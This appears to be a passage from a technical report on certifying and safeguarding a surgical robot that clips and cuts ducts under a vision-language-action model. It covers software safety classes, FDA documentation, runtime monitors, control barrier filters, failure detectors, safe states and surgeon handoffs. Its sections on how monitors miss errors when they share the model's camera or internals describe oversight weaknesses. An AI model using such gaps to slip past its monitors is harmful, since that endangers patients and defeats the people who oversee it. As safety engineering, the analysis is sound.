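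Team-NB also suggests auditing any supplier of class B or C SOUP, on site or by questionnaire, and says the company can't use the component if the supplier fails the audit. A large AI developer may have little reason to let a small surgical company audit it.

A more basic objection to the SOUP label is that the company has fine-tuned the model. Team-NB says a company can treat open-source code as SOUP if it uses the code unchanged, but has to treat it as its own software once it makes changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so by the same reasoning the finished clipping model is the company's own class C software. If the company instead froze the original weights and trained a small added network, it could call only the frozen part SOUP, but the two parts would be separate mainly in the documentation, because they determine each movement together.

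The SOUP label is attractive because it removes the need for a detailed design, which can't usefully be written for a learned model anyway. A reviewer should ask what the company offers in place of that design. The company could sensibly record the original VLA as SOUP and treat the fine-tuned model as its own. Under AAMI's text, it can't go further and call the device's whole software system SOUP. An online service would be a particularly bad choice of SOUP because, as Zhou notes, a supplier's update can change a product's behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same.

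### When a separate monitor can lower the model's class

Segregation means keeping software components from affecting each other in unintended ways, for example by running them on separate processors or in separate areas of memory. Under Team-NB's tests for segregation, other software must not be able to change a safety component's data or code, delay it, or corrupt anything they share. The company could test some of this by running the VLA at full load, then crashing it, and checking whether the monitor still responds on time.

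Parts of one software system can have different classes if they are segregated. For example, a component that only displays the patient's name might be in class A while the clipping model stays in class C. The whole system still takes the highest class of any of its parts.

Only a safeguard outside the model's software system can lower the model's own class. The Johner Institute says that a second, independent software system on its own hardware can do this, whereas a monitor inside the same software system can reduce the risk but not the class. Team-NB's older answers allowed a reduction only when the safeguard was pure hardware, but IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) has since moved classification towards a risk-based approach. A monitor that exists to prevent serious injury belongs in class C itself.

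So the maker might put a monitor on a separate computer, have it block any clip outside the surgeon's marks, and claim that the VLA is now in class A. A regulator should reject this claim in any of the following cases:

- The monitor and the VLA use the same camera, so glare can mislead both even if their software is perfectly segregated.
- The monitor relies on the VLA's own estimate of where the duct is, or on how confident the VLA is.
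- The monitor covers only some of the serious hazards. Blocking misplaced clips does nothing about an instrument that tears tissue on the way to the duct.
- Stopping the robot is itself dangerous, for example with a clip half closed on an artery.
- The company hasn't measured how often the monitor misses a dangerous command.

The case for a class lower than C is much stronger for hazards with a simple physical limit. If the mechanism can't press hard enough to tear tissue, it won't do so whatever force the model commands. No such limit ensures that the marked structure is the cystic duct, so the model is hard to move out of class C.

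Moving from class C to class B would also gain little, because it mainly removes the requirement for detailed design. The Johner Institute, which sells help with such documentation, thinks arguments about B and C are mostly a waste of time and recommends developing everything to class C. That seems right for the clipping device. The company can still use the monitor as a risk control without asking for less scrutiny of the model.

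### The current edition and its revision

As of December 2026, the edition of IEC 62304 to use is the 2006 text with the 2015 amendment, sometimes called version 1.1. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that this version represents the state of the art, although the EU hadn't yet formally harmonised it.

IEC withdrew a draft second edition of IEC 62304 around the end of 2021. A new committee draft in 2025 received nearly 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the working group was preparing another. The Johner Institute doesn't expect a final draft before 2028, which could put publication in 2029. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a vendor's article, says that the final-draft phase began in May 2026 and that publication could come late this year. That conflicts with the working group's reported plans, so the article is a poor basis for a company's schedule.

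The content of the second edition could still change. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes two levels of rigour that replace the three classes, with B and C merged into the upper level. Slides from Qualio, a software company, list new requirements for planning AI development among the changes in the 2025 draft. But according to IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. If the final version keeps this arrangement, it won't settle how to verify a VLA. The clipping device would be in the upper level, and its maker can prepare by working to class C now.

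### Standards for surgical robots, autonomy and AI testing

IEC 62304 covers only the software, so other standards apply to the rest of the device. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, covers dangers such as electric shock, overheating and moving parts, and requires equipment to stay safe after any single fault. It also requires the company to identify the device's essential performance, meaning the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For the clipping device, this would include closing clips only on the marked structures. However, a model can misread a duct even when every part of the robot works, so tests that break one part at a time won't reveal this error.

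IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. The maker of the commercial robot would already have evidence for many of them. The company adding the VLA would have to work out which test results still hold when commands come from a model instead of the surgeon's hands, and repeat the other tests.

IEC/TR 60601-4-1, the technical report that divides autonomy into four functions, is guidance and contains no requirements. The company can use it to describe who does what during an operation, but a claim to "comply" with it would mean little.

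Standards for testing AI devices are less developed. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) gives general guidance on testing AI systems, and IEEE 2802 (2022) defines terms for evaluating AI medical devices. Neither sets a pass mark for a model that moves surgical instruments. IEC has been drafting IEC 63450, a standard on testing AI-enabled medical devices, and a company should check its status before citing it.

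### FDA documentation levels

The US FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out which software documents a company should submit. Its two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, replaced the earlier Minor, Moderate and Major "levels of concern". The Johner Institute lists possible death or serious injury among the conditions for the Enhanced level, so the clipping device would need Enhanced documentation.

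The FDA's documentation levels overlap with IEC 62304's safety classes but don't match them. The FDA considers the risk before any risk controls, so even a perfect external monitor wouldn't reduce the clipping device to Basic. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the level also reflects the device as a whole, whereas IEC 62304 allows different classes for segregated parts. The FDA's levels determine only what a company submits, so a company with Basic documentation still needs proper design records in case the FDA inspects it.

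Enhanced documentation adds a software design specification and unit and integration tests, the documents that suit a VLA least. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) builds on the 2023 guidance and partly fills this gap. The maker of the clipping device could submit ordinary design documents for the monitor and robot software, and describe the VLA's data, training and validation as the draft recommends. The maker should state plainly that it has no unit tests for the weights, and identify the tests and external limits it relies on instead.

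## Limiting what the model can command with a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor can stop many dangerous commands before they reach the motors, though the clipping model stays in class C. How much the monitor prevents depends on what it can measure. Measuring the instrument's speed is easy, but finding the main bile duct in a camera image is about as hard for the monitor as for the model.

### Model, monitor and fallback controller

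A monitor adds a check between the model and the motors in every control cycle:

1. The model proposes a command, such as moving the clip applier 2 mm to the left.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the instrument and compares the result with its limits.
3. If the command is within the limits, the robot carries it out unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the monitor either changes the command or switches to a fallback controller, a simple and well-understood controller that takes over from the model.

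In the clipping device, the fallback controller might brake the instrument and hold it still. Stopping isn't always safe, so the company has to plan separately for what happens after the instrument stops.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and other software engineers developed it in the 1990s to let people run new control software on working machines without fully trusting it. The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still keep the device safe. If the scissors need 4 mm to stop, switching when they are 1 mm from the main bile duct is too late.

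*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple monitor for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. If radiation passes one threshold, the robot slows down, and if it passes a higher one, the robot halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. The robot ignores its operator in both cases. A surgical robot shouldn't do this, because the surgeon may need the instruments to stop bleeding.

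Monitors tend to enforce either a limited set of rules strongly or a wide set weakly, a trade-off described in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026). A speed cap on the clipping device would hold whatever the model commands, but it wouldn't stop the model from choosing the wrong duct. A learned failure detector might detect many kinds of failure, but it would also miss many. The company probably needs both, and the safety case should make a separate claim for each. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes an argument template for a system with a safety monitor and at least one learned component.

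### Limits on speed, force and workspace

The strictest limits don't depend on the anatomy. A speed cap is the most useful of these because it gives every other safeguard, including the surgeon, more time to respond.

In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) capped the speed of a robot that cut tumours out of artificial kidneys under supervision. The robot could move at up to 60 mm per second in free space, 5 mm near tissue and 2 mm while cutting. The target margin of healthy tissue around the tumour was 6 mm, so at the cutting speed a supervisor had about three seconds to react before the tool could cross it. This is much longer than the 0.8 seconds assumed for the clipping device's surgeon. The supervisor could also halt the arm from a computer, and an assistant could unplug the cutting tool.

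A workspace limit keeps the instrument inside a fixed volume, such as a box around the exposed duct and artery. It prevents large errors, such as a sweep into the liver, but the main bile duct may well be inside the box.

A force limit can prevent tears when the model misjudges depth. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) cites earlier work that limited interaction forces in robotic surgery. Force limits are much less useful for clipping and cutting, because the clip applier has to squeeze hard enough to lock a clip, and the scissors need about as much force to cut the wrong duct as the right one.

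The company can protect a structure by defining a forbidden region around it. The simplest monitor would stop the robot whenever the instrument reached the boundary, but this could interrupt the operation often, and an instrument arriving at full speed would overshoot. A control barrier filter avoids both problems by slowing the instrument as it approaches the boundary.

### How a control barrier filter works

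The filter needs a number that measures how safe the current position is. Let x be the position of the instrument, and define

h(x) = distance to the protected structure − required margin.

If h is positive, the instrument is outside the forbidden region. If h is zero, it is on the boundary. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The rule limits how fast the instrument may approach, and the limit gets tighter as the instrument gets closer. With α = 2 per second, an instrument 10 mm outside the region may approach at up to 20 mm per second. At 2 mm the limit is 4 mm per second, and at the boundary the instrument can't move any closer.

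Of the velocities that satisfy the rule, the filter chooses the one closest to the model's proposed velocity, u_model. This is the velocity u that minimises |u − u_model|² while satisfying the rule. If h is 4 mm and the model commands 12 mm per second towards the main bile duct and 5 mm per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the duct to 8 mm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that this works regardless of the controller's design, so the engineers don't need to understand the VLA.

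If h starts out positive and the rule always holds, the filter provably keeps the instrument out of the forbidden region, even if the model's commands are random. This is because h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Several assumptions have to hold for this to be true of a real robot:

- The instrument starts outside the forbidden region.
- The filter has the correct positions of the instrument and the protected structure.
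- The robot moves as the filter predicts.
- The filter checks commands continuously, or often enough that the gaps don't matter.
- At least one permitted command always exists.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) lists similar assumptions and explains that its own system breaks several of them. The system estimates positions from a camera, applies commands in steps and updates the hazard's position only every fifth step. The paper therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a proven one. When no permitted command exists, the system carries out the model's original command. This may be acceptable in a laboratory, but a surgical device should switch to its fallback controller instead.

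The instrument's brakes also limit the choice of α, because an instrument that follows the rule exactly has to decelerate at α times its speed. With an assumed speed of 20 mm/s and an assumed maximum braking rate of 200 mm/s², α can be at most 10 per second. A small α requires less braking but makes the robot move slowly.

### How large the margin has to be

The required margin has to cover the distance the instrument travels before it stops, plus any error in the measured positions:

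margin = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error.

The table is based on a delay of 0.15 seconds between the camera picture and the start of braking, a deceleration of 200 mm/s², and a position error of 2 mm. The delay is shorter than the 0.3 seconds assumed earlier for the model because a filter needs much less computing. Agarwal's filter took about 2 milliseconds per check, compared with 177 milliseconds for each call to the VLA.

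| Speed | Travel during delay | Travel while braking | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm/s | 3.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 6.0 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 1.5 mm | 0.25 mm | 2.0 mm | 3.75 mm |
| 5 mm/s | 0.75 mm | 0.06 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.8 mm |
| 2 mm/s | 0.3 mm | 0.01 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.3 mm |

Slowing from 20 to 5 mm per second more than halves the margin. Slowing further reduces it only slightly, because most of the remaining margin comes from position error.

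The anatomy leaves little room for such margins, because a clip on the cystic duct can be very close to the main bile duct. Suppose the 10 mm of cleared duct required by the operating domain starts 2 mm from the main bile duct, and the three clips and the cut take up 8 mm. A 6 mm margin would then leave only 6 mm to work in, and the filter would block the task. A 2.8 mm margin would leave 9.2 mm, which is enough. If scarring has pulled the ducts together, even the smaller margin may leave no room, and the device should leave the clipping to the surgeon.

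A position error of 2 mm may also be too optimistic. When Kilmer and colleagues compared their system's estimate of the tumour's centre with CT scans of the artificial kidneys, the error averaged 2.13 mm with a standard deviation of 1.04 mm. A safety margin has to cover unusually large errors too. Allowing for two standard deviations above the average gives a position error of about 4.2 mm, which raises the margin at 5 mm per second to about 5 mm. That would leave only 7 mm of the cleared duct in the example, so the filter would block the task again.

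The clipping device also has to touch some of the structures that the filter protects. While it clips the cystic duct, the filter should keep it away from the artery, but moments later it has to clip the artery. Agarwal's filter covers only objects that the robot should never touch, so the maker of the clipping device would need a rule for switching protection on and off. A mistake in that rule could remove protection when it is needed.

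### Barrier filters in experiments

In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on narrow surgical policies, not foundation models. They placed a forbidden sphere or cylinder in the robot's way while it picked up a needle or a piece of gauze. The filter allows for errors in its prediction of how the robot will move, and its second rule keeps the instrument near positions that appeared in the demonstrations.

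Agarwal tested a filter on π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, while it controlled a robot arm moving household objects around an obstacle that the arm wasn't supposed to disturb. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot entered the forbidden zone or touched or disturbed the obstacle.

| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: needle picking around a cylinder, simulated | 98% | 0% |
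| Hu and colleagues: needle and gauze picking, da Vinci research robot, 10 trials | 100% | 0% |
| Agarwal: six kinds of obstacle motion, simulated | 66% | 27% |
| Agarwal: physical arm, 16 trials each | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Vision probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Hu and colleagues gave the filter the exact shape and position of each forbidden zone, whereas Agarwal's filter had to find the obstacle with a camera. But perception was only part of the problem. In one simulated condition, Agarwal's system disturbed the obstacle in 22% of trials, and giving it the exact geometry and motion reduced this only to 18%.

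The zero in the first row is also a favourable case, from a policy trained by reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations. With other policies and tasks in the same simulator, the filtered robot still entered the zone in up to 18% of trials, despite the proof. At least one of the proof's assumptions presumably failed in those trials. It may have been the bound on the prediction error, which the researchers based on errors they had measured. An unusual movement could produce a larger error.

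A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from doing its job. A diffusion policy (which produces movements by refining random numbers) picked up the needle in 99% of simulated trials when the team ignored collisions. With the filter on, it entered the zone in 5% of trials with the cylinder, but picked up the needle without a collision in only 12%. The filter doesn't report its changes to the model, so the model may keep commanding movement in the same direction. In the clipping device, this would mean more handoffs to the surgeon.

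The filter's effectiveness also depends on how much of the robot it protects. When Agarwal's filter covered the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, collisions with stationary obstacles fell from 31% to 25%. In keyhole surgery, the equivalent of the wrist and forearm is the instrument's long shaft, which can press on the liver outside the camera's view.

Some researchers put the limits inside the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier rules while the VLA is generating its movement. This method avoided collisions in 83% of simulated trials with stationary obstacles. It lets the robot plan around an obstacle instead of running into a limit at the last moment. But the monitor is no longer a separate component, so the company would find it harder to argue that a fault in the model can't affect the monitor.

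None of these results comes close to what a surgical safety case needs. The median error in Agarwal's estimates of a stationary obstacle's centre was about 21 mm, more than the length of cleared duct in the clipping task. The results do show that a filter can prevent many collisions without changes to the model, and that its performance depends heavily on accurate positions.

### Detecting failures and unfamiliar pictures

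Barrier filters need a structure to protect. A failure detector instead checks for signs that the whole task is about to go wrong, and an unfamiliar-input detector checks for images or positions unlike those in the training data. The second rule in the filter by Hu and colleagues is a simple unfamiliar-input detector for the instrument's position. For the clipping device, an image-based detector might flag smoke, a new type of endoscope or heavy scarring.

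Most failure detectors for VLAs produce a score at each step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) sets the threshold using scores from successful runs, so that a new successful run should cause a false alarm with at most a chosen probability, such as 5%. This limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the limit while missing every failure. The limit also holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that the same kind of guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, but a surgical team most needs the detector in unfamiliar ones.

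Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, also tried to limit missed failures. They trained a small network to predict failures from a VLA's internal numbers before they happen, and looked for a threshold that would keep false alarms below one target and timely detections above another. They did this in 14 runs, each with different training data or a different random start. In four to seven of the runs, depending on the targets, no threshold was good enough, so the method returned none. A company using this method would learn before release if its detector was too weak.

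In the other runs, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%. The false-alarm targets were also loose, allowing false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful runs.

The missed failures are more worrying. Averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%, the detector caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks with a physical robot, and 26% on an unfamiliar task. Some other detectors depended even more on familiarity. One that compared the VLA's internal numbers with those from earlier successes and failures caught 71% on familiar simulated tasks but only 16% when the task needed a new skill.

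Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose the clipping model fails in 10 of 1,000 operations, and a detector catches 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It would catch eight failures, miss two and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. Surgeons might soon ignore them. The alarms would be more useful if the device paused for a few seconds and asked the surgeon to check the duct than if it gave up on the task.

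A detector of this kind would be a reasonable extra safeguard, but the safety case shouldn't depend on it to prevent serious injury, at least until someone has measured how often it misses on surgical images.

### When the monitor and the model misread the same picture

A monitor needs the location of the main bile duct to keep the scissors away from it. If the monitor gets that location from the same camera image as the model, both can make the same mistake.

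Suppose the model picks the wrong duct in 1% of operations and the monitor fails to recognise the main bile duct in 1%. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1 in 10,000 operations (0.01 × 0.01). But if the same images cause both failures, the monitor fails exactly when the model does, so both fail in 1 in 100 operations and the monitor adds no protection against this error.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The general formula is

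P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the model has failed).

If the monitor misses 30% of the model's errors, the model and the monitor both fail in three of every 1,000 operations. This is 30 times the rate the company would get by assuming that they fail independently, so a reviewer should reject any safety case that multiplies the two failure rates. The company has to measure how often the monitor fails on the pictures the model gets wrong. If the model errs on 1% of test scenes, 10,000 scenes would supply about 100 such pictures.

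Some monitors depend on the model even more directly. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a barrier filter that tells the target from the obstacles using the VLA's own attention, the part of the network that weighs which areas of the picture matter. This makes the filter fast, and it reduced collisions with moving obstacles by more than 43% on average compared with an earlier method that analysed the scene only once. But if the VLA mistook the main bile duct for its target, a filter like this would probably stop protecting the duct. The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues has a similar weakness because it reads the internal numbers of the model it checks.

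A separate model doesn't guarantee independence either. Agarwal used a vision-language model to name the object that the filter should protect. In six of 624 trials, the model gave the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate didn't change, so anyone looking only at averages would have missed the problem.

The company can make shared failures less likely by giving the monitor different information:

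- **The surgeon's marks.** These come from a person, but the surgeon looks at the same picture and can make the same mistake. The monitor also has to track the marks as the tissue moves.
- **Fluorescence imaging.** A dye makes the bile ducts glow under near-infrared light, which gives the monitor a different picture. Kilmer and colleagues note that such signals penetrate only a few millimetres of soft tissue and vary with how much dye the tissue takes up, so inflamed or fatty tissue could hide a duct.
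- **A scan from before the operation.** This can reveal unusual anatomy, but the tissue changes shape once the surgeon starts pulling and cutting.

The monitor could also stop the device whenever these sources disagree. This should prevent more injuries than trusting any one source, but the device would stop more often.

### Injuries that no geometric limit prevents

The most important of these injuries is a smooth, accurate cut of the wrong duct. If the surgeon and the monitor both mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the filter will guide the scissors to it with speed, force and position all within their limits. The image may also look familiar, because this mistake happens when the main bile duct looks like the cystic duct.

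Geometric limits also miss errors that can happen in the correct location, such as cutting an artery before it is clipped or placing a clip that doesn't lock. A forbidden region can only protect a structure that someone has already found.

For these hazards, the safety case has to rely on other controls, such as the surgeon's approval before each clip and cut, or on evidence that the model identifies ducts correctly. For each hazard on its list, the company should write down which limit would stop it and what that limit has to measure. A limit that depends on the position of the main bile duct is only as reliable as the method of finding that duct.

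### UpDoc and insulin pumps

Another way to limit a model is to keep it away from the dangerous decision. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, does this. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), when UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance six months later, the company called the app the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

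A clinician first sets up a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target glucose range and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, chat or keypad, and the app tells the patient how much insulin to take. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm calculates the dose. The algorithm is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. By default, it can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that isn't in the plan, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

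This design probably made clearance much easier. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, with an older insulin calculator, d-Nav, as its predicate. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical tests. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model, so it doesn't show how the agency would evaluate one that made the decisions itself.

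The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan. Without a new submission, UpDoc can change some default settings, add types of insulin, extend the dosing options, redesign the interface and add new ways to enter data. Every change has to "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic" and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged, so the company can't use the plan to let the language model choose doses. The updated software must pass all its automated tests, and readings imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly.

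The separation doesn't remove every risk the language model poses. If the model records a spoken glucose reading of 85 as 185, the algorithm will calculate a dose from the wrong number. The 20% limit then restricts the damage by allowing a change of at most six units for a patient taking 30.

UpDoc instructs patients and moves no device, so the patient still has to inject the insulin and can notice that a dose looks odd.

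Automatic insulin pumps are closer to the clipping device because they act without waiting for the patient. A glucose sensor sends readings to an algorithm, and the pump delivers the dose the algorithm calculates. These pumps are spreading beyond type 1 diabetes. *FDA Clears Twiist Insulin Pump for Type 2* (Yesil, 2026) reports a recent clearance and describes a shift in type 2 care from manual dosing to control by algorithms.

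An insulin pump is much easier to monitor than a surgical robot. Its output is a single number, so a cap on insulin per hour covers every possible command. The monitor can enforce that cap using the pump's delivery record, without interpreting images. If the sensor fails, the pump can usually fall back on a preset rate, and harm typically develops over many minutes or hours. The cap would work just as well if a foundation model replaced the dosing algorithm, although a dose below the cap could still be too much for a patient whose glucose was already low. The clipping device has none of these advantages. It chooses movements in several directions at once, its most important limit depends on anatomy, and a clip closes in an assumed 0.4 seconds.

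Among surgical systems, the kidney robot has the design closest to UpDoc's. Kilmer and colleagues used a learned network only to estimate the positions of the tumour and surrounding tissue. A planner written by engineers turned this estimate into a cutting path, and a supervisor approved each path before the robot moved. They avoided a policy that maps images directly to movements because its next action can't be guaranteed and a cut into a tumour may go unnoticed until it is too late to correct. The robot removed all eight tumours with 77 cuts, without cutting into any of them.

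That success was on artificial kidneys without blood flow, and the team had to train the network separately for each patient's anatomy. Still, a clipping device could work the same way, with a learned model marking the duct, a surgeon confirming the mark and ordinary software placing the clips. A company that lets a VLA choose the movements instead should explain in its safety case what patients gain from the extra risk.

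## Stopping the device and handing control to a surgeon

When a monitor rejects the clipping model's command, the robot still has to do something with the instruments inside the patient. Cutting the power, which makes many machines safe, could leave a clip half closed on the cystic artery. The company therefore has to choose a safe state for every stage of the task, meaning a condition in which the device causes no harm if nobody touches it. It also has to show that a surgeon can take over from that state in time.

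### Freezing, releasing, withdrawing or finishing

A robot that stops can freeze where it is, release what it holds, withdraw the instrument, or finish the movement it has started. The table shows the likely effect of each in three situations. The clipping device doesn't use needles, but a suturing robot would.

| Response | Clip half closed | Vessel bleeding | Needle in tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
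| Freeze | Clip stays in place, but breathing moves the duct against it | Bleeding continues, unless the jaws are pressing the vessel shut | Breathing can pull the tissue against the needle and tear it |
| Release | Clip may drop off or stay on loosely | Bleeding gets worse if the jaws were holding the vessel | Needle may drift out of view |
| Withdraw | Instrument drags the duct with it | View improves, but any pressure on the vessel goes | Tissue tears unless the needle follows its own curve back |
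| Finish | Clip seals the structure, which helps only if it is the right one | A clip on that vessel helps; a further cut doesn't | Needle comes through, if nothing important is in its path |

Freezing the arm is the best default because it does nothing new to the patient, but it may be safe only briefly. A patient on a ventilator takes a breath roughly every five seconds, and each breath moves the duct while the frozen clip stays still. Engineers can make the arm give way slightly when tissue pulls on it, and the anaesthetist can briefly pause the ventilator.

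The ethics paper *The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) asks whether an uncertain robot would freeze mid-operation or make a choice without the surgeon. Jones and Bramstedt want developers to give the robot a way to tell the surgeon when it is uncertain. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the instruments should do while the surgeon works out what is wrong.

### A safe state for each stage

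For each stage, the company could choose the response that would do the least harm if the model has misread the anatomy and the surgeon is slow to respond. Under this rule, the device should never start an irreversible action after a stop, and it should keep holding anything it already holds. It should finish an irreversible action already under way only if stopping halfway would be worse.

For the clipping device, the rule might give the following results. They are assumptions that surgeons would have to check on living tissue.

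| Stage | Safe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument approaching a structure | Brake and hold | It isn't touching anything yet |
| Jaws around the structure, clip open | Hold without closing | Pulling away could catch nearby tissue |
| Clip closing | Finish closing if the fault is elsewhere, such as a frozen camera; hold if the monitor doubts the target | A half-closed clip can crush a structure without sealing it |
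| Scissors around a clipped structure | Hold without cutting | A clipped structure can wait |
| Scissors closing | Stop at once | A partial cut in the wrong duct is usually easier to repair than a complete one |
| Bleeding after a cut | Keep any grip and hand over immediately | Opening the jaws could release the vessel |

Clipping and cutting an artery are both irreversible, but the robot should finish only the clipping before handing control to the surgeon. If the clips on either side are secure, a half-cut artery shouldn't bleed, so there is no benefit to completing the cut.

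The short routine written by engineers, rather than the model, should finish closing the clip, because the model may have failed. The routine needs power, which affects the design of the emergency stop. IEC 60204-1, a standard for industrial machinery, distinguishes stops that cut power immediately, those that brake first and then cut power, and those that leave the power on. The clipping device probably needs two controls. A pause pedal would stop the model and put the robot into the safe state for that stage. A separate emergency stop would brake the arms and cut their power, in case the robot itself malfunctions. Staff would then need a way to open the jaws by hand and detach the arms from the patient.

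Other devices need different safe states. Agler counts ventilators with closed-loop control as autonomous devices. A patient who can't breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if the ventilator stops, so its safe state is to keep running at a fixed setting and sound an alarm. If the machine fails completely, staff can ventilate the patient by squeezing a bag by hand. For an infusion pump, the safe state depends on the drug. Stopping a strong painkiller is usually safe for a while, but stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure can kill a patient quickly.

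The clipping device's safe state changes every few seconds, whereas a ventilator's can usually stay the same for hours, so the clipping device's software has to track the stage of the procedure reliably. The rabbit experiments suggest that it shouldn't rely on video alone, since the stage recogniser's output matched the surgeon's judgement only about a quarter of the time. Simpler signals would be more dependable, such as which instrument is attached, how far its jaws have closed and how many clips it has used.

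### The handoff step by step

A handoff is the transfer of control from the device to a clinician. Either side can start it. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* states that the system should request a handoff as soon as it recognises a problem, and that when the surgeon starts one, the system should give up control safely with the least possible delay. For the clipping device, a handoff could have six steps:

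1. Detect the problem. A monitor, the robot's own checks or the surgeon triggers the stop. The company has to measure how many dangerous situations trigger nothing, and how late the other triggers come.
2. Alert the surgeon. A sound and a message in the console picture announce the stop. Tests have to show that surgeons notice the alert in a noisy operating theatre and don't confuse it with other alarms.
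3. Hold the safe state. The robot does this at the same time as the alert, without waiting for a response. Tests on tissue have to show that the hold stays safe for longer than the slowest surgeons need.
4. Show the surgeon the state. The screen gives the stage, the reason for stopping, what each instrument is holding and how many clips are in place. Surgeons should be able to answer questions about these after a short look, and the display has to be right even when the model is wrong.
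5. Confirm control. The surgeon takes the hand controls and presses a pedal. The company has to prove that the model and the surgeon never have control together, and that the transfer itself moves nothing. If the surgeon's fingers are apart while the jaws grip an artery, a careless design would open the jaws.
6. Resume the operation. The surgeon continues by hand or restarts the model. The company has to prove that the model can't restart by itself, and that every entry condition is checked afresh when the surgeon restarts it. Otherwise the device might miscount the clips after the surgeon has placed one by hand.

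### The time budget

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on self-driving cars, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation disengages. In surgery, the more useful time budget is how long the surgeon has before the patient is harmed.

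Suppose the instrument moves at 20 mm per second and the surgeon needs two seconds to take over (both figures are assumed). If the robot kept moving during those two seconds, the tip would travel 40 mm, four times the length of cleared duct. To limit that distance to 3 mm, the robot would have to slow to 1.5 mm per second, and a 40 mm movement would then take about 27 seconds.

Pressing stop is quicker than taking over. But if the surgeon needs 0.8 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, as assumed earlier, the tip would still travel 16 mm, which is too far. The robot therefore has to stop itself in dangerous situations and stay in a safe state for as long as the surgeon needs to take over.

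Four of the hazards listed earlier happen too fast for the surgeon to interrupt: a clip closing, scissors closing, a sudden push into tissue, and a movement based on an outdated image.

A slow approach to the wrong duct is a borderline case. It takes two seconds, so a surgeon who needs 0.8 seconds could stop it with 1.2 seconds to spare. But the surgeon may not know to stop it, because it may look exactly like an approach to the right duct.

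People can realistically deal with a clip that hasn't locked, if they can see it, and with bleeding after the device has stopped. The time allowed was five seconds for the clip and ten seconds for the bleeding.

### What happens when surgical robots stop

Surgeon-controlled robots already stop during operations. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots in an FDA database from 2000 to 2013. In 1,104 of these reports (10.4%), the surgical team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, continue without it or reschedule. The table shows how often teams did each of these after three kinds of problem, and some teams did more than one.

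| Problem | Reports | Restarted the robot | Continued without it | Rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 3% | 9% | 2% |

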